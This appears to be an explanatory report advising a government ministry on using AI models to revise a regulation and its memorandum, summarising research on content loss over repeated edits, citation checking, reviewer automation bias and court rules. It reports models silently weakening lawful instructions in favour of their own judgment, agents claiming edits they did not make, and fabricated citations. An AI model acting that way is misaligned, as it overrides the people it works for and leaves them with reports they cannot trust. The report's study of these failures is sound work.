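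One of the documents is the accounts ledger of a non-profit organisation. The first instruction splits it into separate files by type of expense, and the second merges the files back into one list in date order. Each such pair is a round trip. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits, and the score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity from 0 to 1.

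The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, programming, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of instructions, and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model does not need for the task.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each domain. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, but writing the same amount as 0.2 kilograms does not affect it.

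A model could score well by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted the instruction at least partly in 93.8% of them, and only partly in about one in six. A partial change is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

### What remained after 20 edits

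The table gives results for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs with a critical failure, which the researchers define as a drop in the score of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
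| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. A ministry that tests a model on a single revision therefore learns little about how the draft will look after twenty revisions.

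Results also varied by domain. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met that standard, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, ordinary prose lost more than repetitive, highly structured text. A regulation has features of both, with numbered provisions written in full sentences.

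### A few large failures

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip. If every round trip had kept the same share, ten would have left

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56%

The observed figure is 71.5%, so the damage slowed. One reason is that most work environments had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, and later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated the same round trip ten times, but only 67% when the tasks varied. The ministry's 20 requests will nearly all be different.

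Critical failures also seem to cluster in certain documents and tasks. GPT 5.4 had one in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. With the same independent risk each time, the share of runs with at least one after ten round trips would be

1 − (1 − 0.139)¹⁰ ≈ 78%

In fact it was 55.2%. Some runs were evidently much safer than others, although the repeated tasks may explain part of this gap too.

Critical failures caused about 80% of the points GPT 5.4 lost. The average run lost 32.7 points, counting every fall in the score and ignoring occasional recoveries, and 26.4 of those points came from critical failures. Runs that had a critical failure lost about 48 points each this way. All the smaller errors together accounted for about 6 points per run. The 71.5% average describes a typical draft poorly because many drafts stay close to the original and others lose about half of their content. A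 critical failure can still occur in the sixth revision after five clean ones.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The rest was content that was present but wrong. An official may notice that a 40-page regulation has shrunk to 34 pages, but a changed deadline is harder to spot because it doesn't affect the page count.

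GPT 5.2 did worse on tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting it, than on local changes to the text. Its average score for one round trip was 94.0% when a task needed one kind of operation and 82.6% when it needed five. Asking a model to "move the exemptions into one section" is therefore riskier than asking it to "replace 'yearly' with 'every 12 months'", and an official should make the two requests separately.

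### Longer documents, extra files and basic tools

Laban and colleagues cut five documents to different lengths and gave GPT 5.4 the same tasks on each version. After ten round trips (20 edits), it kept 91.4% of the content in the 1,000-token versions and 59.9% in the 10,000-token versions. Each additional 1,000 tokens reduced the share kept by about 0.7 percentage points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. The well regulation is longer than any document in this experiment, but the five documents were lists of entries, such as a calendar and a playlist, so the trend may not carry over to a regulation.

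Irrelevant files also lowered scores more after repeated round trips. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten. An official who has finished with the consultation record should therefore start a new conversation for revisions, with only the draft and the documents needed for the change.

Basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered the final scores of four GPT models by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With the tools, the models had more text to process, and they often still wrote out whole files. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents edit files in their native formats, also found that performance dropped substantially as tasks required agents to track more steps and preserve more of the document's structure.

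### How far these figures apply today

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification of the study, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and under 1% for Python. The tools in the experiment were simple, whereas commercial products can add checks and software designed for a particular kind of document. The benchmark does not measure whether users got what they wanted.

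Nobody reviewed the documents between edits in the test, whereas a careful official would. The test also had models reverse their own edits, which the ministry will rarely ask for, and one cannot tell from a low score whether the original edit or the reversal went wrong. These differences suggest that a supervised draft would do better than the scores imply, although the ministry's draft is longer than the documents in the main test.

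Models have also improved quickly. The version of GPT 4o in the study scored 14.7%, and the version of GPT 5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The study predates the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026, so 71.5% is not an estimate for a model the ministry would use now.

A model can also depart from an instruction it has understood, so better copying would not prevent every silent change. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without flagging it in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

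On legal tasks, the rates were 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest. These figures are rough because the 145 prompts were spread over 12 business areas, leaving only about a dozen for each. The tasks also involved new drafts, not revisions. Still, a model that softens payment terms might soften a penalty clause too. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, the model admitted to substituting its own judgment in about three-quarters of them. An official can ask the model whether its draft departs from the instructions, but an answer of "no" may be wrong.

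### Rewriting the text or editing it in place

In a targeted edit, the model supplies only the passage to replace and its new wording. Ordinary software then replaces the passage and leaves every other character unchanged.

An invented example shows how much this reduces the risk. Suppose the regulation has 300 provisions, and each time a model rewrites one, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it alters the meaning by accident. Twenty complete rewrites produce 6,000 opportunities for error, so the chance of at least one is

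1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

If the model rewrites only three provisions in each round, there are 60 opportunities for a copying error, and the chance of at least one is about 0.6%. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, which the critical failures in DELEGATE-52 suggest is unlikely. Even so, a provision the model never rewrites cannot pick up a copying error.

Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, compared the two approaches on short research papers with one planted fault each. Rewriting a whole block fixed the fault but changed an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 cases, while a one-line edit preserved it every time. These figures illustrate the danger without measuring it, because Yang wrote the rewriting script to make that change. (Yang's own product also uses PatchWrite.)

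A second experiment is more informative, because a real model, Qwen3.7-Plus, proposed the edits. The software accepted 75% of them and rejected the rest because the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing. Of the accepted edits, 94% left the unrelated sentence intact, so even a restricted edit can change text it was not meant to change. In normal use, PatchWrite rewrites the whole block when it cannot make a valid edit. The ministry should ask whether its own tool does the same, since the official may not notice the switch.

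The instruction can help too. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, studied computer code, where unnecessary changes also make a revision harder to review. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They then measured

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the program with the bug, M the model's repair, G the smallest repair, and d the difference between two versions as a share of their length. A repair that changes only what it must scores zero. In one case, a one-line change would have fixed the program, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

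Adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of programs that worked after repair by 2.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. However, about two-thirds of the average excess remained, and neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably removed it.

An edit made in the right place can still introduce errors. In *FilingLoop*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents revise company filings in response to comments like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The software accepted a replacement only if the passage to be replaced appeared exactly once in the filing, which stops an edit from changing the wrong clause. Even so, agents using GPT-6.1 Sol made at least one harmful revision, such as adding an unsupported claim or a contradiction,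 in 5.8% of the audited tasks. The rate was 4.5% when the agents carried over lessons from earlier cases. The same model graded the work, and the researchers did not measure how often people would agree with its grades.

FilingLoop also records which edits the software actually made, because an agent can report a change that does not appear in the document. The ministry should likewise check the file rather than rely on the model's description of what it did.

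### Keeping distant sections in step

Targeted edits can also cause problems elsewhere in the document. If the model changes only the definition of "private well" in section 2, an exemption in section 31 may no longer make sense. The model has to identify which other provisions depend on the one it is editing.

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by mapping the document first. A model records which passages refer to each other explicitly ("see section 9"), which rely on a definition or assumption made elsewhere, and which cover related subjects. For each edit, the software collects the passages that the target passage depends on and those that depend on it. Searching for similar wording would miss many of these, because a penalty and the duty it enforces may share few words. After the edit, the software checks that references still point to existing passages and that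 terms still match.

The baseline gave the model the whole document but let it change only the target section. Across six models from 2025, LEDGER raised the average consistency score from 56.6% to 76.5%, and the share of valid cross-references from 64.3% to 76.7%. Almost a quarter of the cross-references were therefore still invalid with LEDGER. Part of the gain may come from the choice of baseline, since a model that can change only one section cannot repair a reference in another.

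A regulation is easier to map than most documents because its sections are numbered and its key terms are defined. The team can list every defined term with the sections that use it, and every cross-reference with the subject of the section it should lead to. The cross-reference list is most useful after renumbering, because an entry such as "Section 31(2) refers to the section on closing a well" stays true when the well-closing section gets a new number, and a person can check it in seconds.

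Word processors can update numbered cross-references automatically. But if an official pastes a model's plain text over the original, the references become ordinary digits that no longer update. The official should instead make the changes in the original file.

### Locking text that must not change

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system that gives the model written limits for each edit, called a contract. The contract specifies the document version, the files the model may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and passages that must survive word for word. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name. One model drafts the contract and a second can review it. An ordinary program then enforces it, so the model making the edit cannot relax its own limits.

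In the largest test, the researchers planted a fault in each task, for example by changing another part of the text during the edit. The table compares how often each method completed the task and how many planted faults ended up in the saved document.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing an exact passage, no other checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
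| Replacing a passage after checking its content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, a program software developers use to merge different versions of a file, merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict but did not catch 123 faults. Git flags a conflict only when changes overlap, so it can merge unwanted changes without flagging them.

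Chen and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive because one run failed during setup. They tested small edits to academic documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. RevGuard cannot tell whether a permitted change is correct, and limits on changes can also be too tight. In an earlier test, 44 of 48 tasks were completed under contracts written by the researchers, compared with 46 under contracts drafted by models.

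RevGuard also checks the document's version before saving, which prevents a revision from overwriting someone else's edits. This problem is likely in a ministry. For example, a lawyer might correct the definitions while the model is rewriting the penalties from an older copy. If the official then saved the model's full text over the current file, the lawyer's corrections would be lost.

The team can apply the same idea without special software. Before each request, the official notes which sections may change and which passages must stay identical, such as the definitions and the maximum fines. Afterwards, a comparison program shows whether the model kept to those limits.

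### One section before and after

Suppose the team has inserted a new section 7 and asks the model to renumber section 12 and update its references. The model returns this:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 12(1) The owner of a private well must test the water every 12 months. | 13(1) The owner of a domestic well must test the water every 12 months. |
| 12(2) The owner must send the result to the municipality within 30 days. | 13(2) The owner may send the result to the municipality within 30 days. |
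| 12(3) This section does not apply to a well closed under section 9. | 13(3) This section does not apply to a well closed under section 9. |

The new version reads as naturally as the old one. A line-by-line comparison, which word processors and free programs can produce in seconds, marks three kinds of change:

- "12" has become "13", as the official requested.
- "private" has become "domestic", a term that section 2 does not define.
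- "must" has become "may", so owners no longer have to report their results.

The official rejects the last two. The comparison does not mark a third error, because the text of subsection (3) has not changed. The rule on closing a well has moved from section 9 to section 10, so that subsection now refers to the wrong section. A comparison exposes changes the model should not have made, but finding those it failed to make requires the list of cross-references.

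Comparison works best with targeted edits. If the model has also polished 150 other sentences, the word "may" is one of several hundred marked changes, and a tired official could accept them all. To help, a program can list every change to a number, a defined term, or the words "must", "may", "shall" and "not", so the official can read those first. PatchWrite has a similar check, which rejects any new figure that does not appear in an approved source. But such a filter would miss a change from "30 days" to "30 working days" because the number stays the same, so someone still has to read the remaining changes.

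Asking a model whether two versions of a document mean the same thing is a poor substitute for scoring them with a program. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate pairs of documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their own programs. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the two versions looked alike.

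The team also has to choose the right earlier version to compare against. If nobody notices the added word "domestic" in round 6, it becomes part of the old text in round 7, and later comparisons between consecutive drafts won't mark it. The official should compare each new draft with the previous one and, at regular intervals, with the last version that a lawyer read in full. Every difference from the version the lawyer read should match a request that someone in the ministry made.

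## Checking the finished draft

Someone has to check the finished regulation and its memorandum before the minister signs. The table lists the checks in a practical order. For example, checking whether a judgment exists comes before checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it, because the second check is unnecessary if the judgment does not exist.

| Check | What a program can do | What a qualified reader has to do |
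|---|---|---|
| 1. Does each source exist? | Look up names, courts, dates and numbers in databases | Search elsewhere for anything the program did not find |
| 2. Does it support the statement? | Find the quoted words and flag likely mismatches | Read the passage and its surroundings |
| 3. Is it still in force? | List amendments and later judgments | Decide whether they change the rule in question |
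| 4. Are numbers and dates right? | List every figure and recalculate percentages | Confirm the unit, the period and what the figure counts |
| 5. Do defined terms keep their meaning? | List every use, near-synonym and cross-reference | Decide whether each use fits the definition |
| 6. What is missing? | Compare the draft with a list | Write the list |

The first check requires looking up each reference, because an invented one can look right. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which fabricated references often combined real authors with made-up titles. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper, but reviewers concentrate on the research and probably look up few references.

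The second check requires closer reading. American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading case summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

The third check matters most where the law has changed recently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models were reliable on long-established contract principles but often wrong about newer rules, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7%, so this check is needed even when a model's answer sounds confident.

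For the fourth check, a program can confirm that a laboratory standard contains the number 10, but a reader has to notice that the standard measures nitrate as nitrogen. For the fifth, the team can reuse its lists of defined terms and cross-references from the revision stage.

Someone who has not yet read the draft should write the list for the sixth check, because a reader who starts with the draft tends to think about what is in it. The list might include the authorities a water lawyer would expect, the conditions in the parent statute and the practical obstacles that respondents raised. A lawyer should redo the research from scratch for the few questions whose answers could make the regulation invalid.

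### How many errors reviewers catch

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Few experiments have measured it in lawyers or officials reviewing AI-written documents, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

The closest parallel to the ministry's task is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained planted errors. According to Epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe.

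Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A lawyer who finds the first ten citations correct may likewise check the rest less carefully. But the researchers chose the error rate and simulated the system, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

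Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work like their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on an identification task less often than members of the public.

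*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists who used a model made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and usually caught them. Because that figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it may leave out hallucinations they overlooked.

The doctors who sent faulty replies were experts doing familiar work, and so is a ministry lawyer checking a legal memorandum. Expertise reduces the risk of missing an error, but a quick read is still not enough. Even judges have missed such errors. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes.

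The best legal evidence concerns errors made by people. In Worledge and colleagues' trial, law students reviewed debt-collection files, completing 204 reviews with an AI assistant and 204 without one. Some files had more than one reviewer. The table shows how many reviews were of defective files and how many of those caught the defect.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of defective files in each group | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
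|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Reducing the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Amending the complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Unaided students caught the defect 78% of the time and assisted students 89% of the time, although most of the gain comes from six reviews in the second row. The court did worse. Among 92 requests for judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for refusal, and the court had refused none of them on those grounds. Even the unaided students may have caught more because they had an explicit checklist, or because they had up to ten minutes per file, compared with about four at the court.

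### What helps reviewers

General training in AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT gave deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Warnings have also had mixed results in the studies of slanted writing assistants and medical images.

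Training may do more good by changing what people ask. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in using it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Training in using the assistant led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Districts with more judges trained this way resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But appeals are an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a losing party may not notice an error or be able to afford to challenge it.

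How well people check AI output also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

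Explanations help if they make verification easier. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which a model's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that gave them the relevant evidence reduced this effect. The memorandum's checkers should therefore have the cited passage beside each sentence, with enough surrounding text to reveal any qualification. A paragraph in which the model defends its own citation would be less useful and could mislead them.

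### How well programs detect bad citations

Automated checkers can catch many fabricated references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a tool for scientific papers on 100 references known to be fabricated. The tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinations, 28 as only partly matching a real source and 6 as verified. A person who looked up every reference the tool did not verify would catch 94 of the 100.

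A tool that flagged every reference would catch every bad citation, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. The standard measures are recall, the share of bad citations that the tool flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

"Who Checks the Citations?" reports recall and precision for language models checking legal citations. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in American appeals courts before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written descriptions of court judgments, most of them wrong. The tested models could search CourtListener and the web. The table gives results for the system with the highest recall, GPT-5, and the one with the highest precision, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

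| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: nonexistent case | 100% | 94% |
| Recall: name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Recall: misdescribed judgment | 83% | 66% |
| Recall: wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| Recall: all errors | 84% | 63% |
| Precision: all errors | 41% | 76% |

The scores for nonexistent cases probably overstate performance on the fabrications that models actually produce. Liu and colleagues created these errors using abbreviations for law reports that do not exist, whereas a model usually invents a case in a real series. Scores for page numbers are low partly because the page numbering of many judgments is available only in commercial databases. Newer models may still lack that numbering even if they score higher on everything else.

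The agents also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as writing "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". A checker can therefore be useful even on citations written by people.

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. Precision would be lower in a better document, because there are more sound citations to flag by mistake. If b is the share of bad citations in the benchmark, r is recall and p is precision, the share of sound citations that a tool wrongly flags is roughly

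f = r × b × (1 − p) / [p × (1 − b)]

With b = 0.246, f is about 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code. Suppose 2 of the ministry's 40 citations are bad. If each flag concerns a different citation and the tools perform as they did in the benchmark, the average results are:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations flagged, out of 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Sound citations flagged, out of 38 | 15 | 2.4 |
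| Precision in this memorandum | 10% | 34% |
| Chance of missing at least one bad citation | 29% | 61% |

GPT-5 would flag about 17 citations for the official to look up, though most would be sound. Claude Code would flag fewer than four but would probably miss a bad one. Neither result justifies skipping the unflagged citations, but the official can start with the flagged ones.

The official should also give the checker only a few paragraphs at a time. GPT-5 often ran out of its 30 allowed steps, even though half of the excerpts in the benchmark had no more than two case citations. Running out of steps caused more than a third of the misses the researchers analysed.

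### When "not found" means "not in this database"

Some real citations are missing from the databases that checkers use. The benchmark's test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The stronger systems were more likely to keep looking, for instance by searching the web for another judgment that cited the same case.

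Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how much a database's coverage can distort an error rate. Ovcharov built a citation graph, a network that links Ukrainian court decisions to the statute articles they cite. A checker counted an article as hallucinated if it did not appear in the graph. Ovcharov put 100 legal questions to four commercial models and checked the same answers against two versions of the graph, made about ten weeks apart:

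| Citation records in the graph | Citations counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| About 467,000 | 15% to 21% |
| About 331 million | 0.1% to 1.1% |

The smaller graph also flagged 54 citations in answers from a fifth system, and all 54 articles were real. They included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences.

The larger graph flagged only four citations from the main test. Two were invented, with article numbers beyond the end of the code. One was a real article that no decision in the graph cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed article. A checker can therefore flag a citation because the source is invented, old or missing from the database. The ministry should ask which courts, years and types of document a checker covers, especially because it may omit older ministerial regulations. A person should search an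 official source before deleting a citation as false.

### Checking a claim against its source

Models can be good at checking whether a source supports a sentence when they have the source's full text. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, giving them the complete decision with each claim. A quarter of the claims were supported, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter contained something the decision did not mention. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% correctly. It recognised nearly all of the supported claims, but 9% of the claims it labelled as supported were not.

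Models detected contradictions more reliably than missing support. On average, they accepted 4.3% of claims that contradicted the decision and 15.4% of claims that added content the decision did not mention. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the claims with added content, even though its overall accuracy was 81%. The most difficult claims introduced a relevant precedent that the decision never cited.

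Models sometimes relied on general legal knowledge instead of the text. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the statute section number, so the correct label was "not found", but several models accepted the claim. A lawyer might consider "not found" too strict, since the claim describes the offence accurately. Relying on general knowledge is more dangerous if a model approves a sentence that is true of groundwater law in general but cites a judgment that never discusses it.

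These results assume that the checker has the right document in full. Demir and Canbaz also wrote most of the claims with a language model, so real memoranda may contain kinds of error that are missing from the test. Even so, the official will learn more by attaching the judgment and asking about one sentence than by asking whether the memorandum's citations look correct.

### Why a second model can repeat the first one's errors

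A second model checking the draft may have learned the same outdated rule from similar training text. If it is given only the passages that the first model's search returned, it also lacks whatever the search missed. Using the same model to check its own draft helps even less, because its weights and its gaps in knowledge have not changed.

In the Demir and Canbaz results, the seven models' errors overlap strongly. If the errors were independent, three or more models would be expected to be wrong on about 50 of the 3,396 claims, given their separate accuracy rates. The actual number was 290. All seven models were wrong on eight claims, though even one such claim would be very unlikely if errors were independent.

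Demir and Canbaz suggest majority voting to reduce errors, but adding weaker models to a vote can make the result worse. On 158 claims (4.7%), at least four of the seven models were wrong, so a vote could have been wrong more often than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was wrong on about 3%.

A better way to use several models is to have a person check a citation whenever any model flags it. Only the eight claims that all seven models got wrong could then have passed with a wrong label. This produces more false alarms, as in Demir's earlier test of pairing Gemini with a decision model, but resolving a false alarm takes only a lookup.

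The second model's instructions also matter. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges and received both the correct record and a lawyer's argument with a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but openly corrected it in only 9%. When the prompt included a duty to correct errors, the correction rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%. The models may have avoided some errors by remembering the case rather than comparing the argument with the record.

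If a ministry asks a second model for a corrected memorandum, the model may drop a false statement without mentioning it. Officials would then not know to remove the same statement from the regulation or the minister's briefing. It is safer to ask for a numbered list of suspected errors, each with the sentence, the cited passage and the reason for the objection, and have a person make the corrections.

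### What a sample of ten shows

Suppose a busy official chooses 10 of the 40 citations at random, checks them properly and finds nothing wrong. If D of the 40 are bad, the chance of such a clean sample is

C(40 − D, 10) / C(40, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine bad citations, the chance is 5.2%. With ten, it is 3.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of ten therefore rules out ten or more bad citations among the 40 but not nine.

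Nine is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because the official would also see a clean sample if every citation were sound. The table gives the limit for larger samples.

| Citations checked, all sound | Bad citations that could remain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 |
| 35 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 |

The official has to check 38 of the 40 citations to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one. This matters because fabricated references often appear in small numbers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, fewer than two per affected paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) likewise found that most affected papers at computational linguistics conferences had only a few, mixed in with genuine references.

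The limits in the table also assume that the official recognises every bad citation in the sample. If the official notices only 80% of them, a clean sample of ten is compatible with up to 11 bad citations. The ministry can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting a few errors in a copy of an old memorandum.

### When sampling is enough

Checking a random sample is acceptable when the conclusion would still hold despite the errors that a sample with no mistakes cannot rule out. Suppose a model classifies 130 of the 200 consultation responses as favouring yearly testing, and an official checks 60 of the 200 at random and finds no mistakes. Up to eight of the 200 classifications could still be wrong, but even if all eight were wrongly counted as favourable, 122 responses would support yearly testing. The memorandum can safely refer to "most respondents" but should not give 130 as an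 exact count.

The sample has to be random, because the first 60 responses may all come from one campaign. If the sample contains a mistake, the official should recalculate the limit and look for the same mistake in similar responses.

When a single error could invalidate a rule, change someone's obligations or mislead a court, a person must check every item rather than a sample. That means every citation and quotation in the memorandum, and every duty, power, deadline, amount and definition in the regulation. Automated tools can set the order in which the person reads these items, but the person must still read the ones the tools don't flag.

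## Filing in court

A well owner fined under the new regulation asks a court to strike it down. The ministry's lawyer has two weeks to reply and asks a model to turn the memorandum into a brief. If a bad citation got through the earlier checks, it will reach a judge in a brief the lawyer has signed, and the well owner's lawyer has a strong reason to look it up.

### What a signature vouches for

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. An invented judgment fails that test. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case of this kind, the court wrote that "[a] fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" a line quoted by the legal writer Bryan Garner.

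Rule 11 fits false quotations less well, because the argument they support may be correct. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a brief contained invented quotations but made valid legal arguments. A federal district court in North Carolina relied on its inherent authority to punish abuse of its own process, rather than on Rule 11. Other courts have used Rule 11 in similar cases.

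Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule does not define "accurately cited", so a lawyer might argue that a misgrounded citation, which cites a real source that does not support the claim, complies if the name and page are right. However, the signer also vouches that there are good grounds for the document.

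These duties do not depend on how an error arose. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". The ministry's lawyer is as responsible for a citation copied from the memorandum as for one found in a library.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows lighter checking of some tools, but it also requires lawyers to review the output before filing, including its citations, and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority. In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The court also expects the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure they do.

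According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the federal court in Nebraska also requires every brief to include a certificate stating either that nobody used generative AI to draft it or that a human signatory verified all the generated text.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do | Does it require disclosure of AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | American lawyers, as guidance | Review AI output before filing it | Only where a court's own rules do |
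| Nebraska's federal court (December 2024) | Anyone who files a brief | Verify all generated text | Yes, in every brief |
| *Ayinde* (2025) | Lawyers in England and Wales | Check AI research against authoritative sources | No |
| Florida's Rule 2.515 (June 2026) | Anyone who signs a filing | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | No, and local courts may not require it |

### Four cases and the checks that failed

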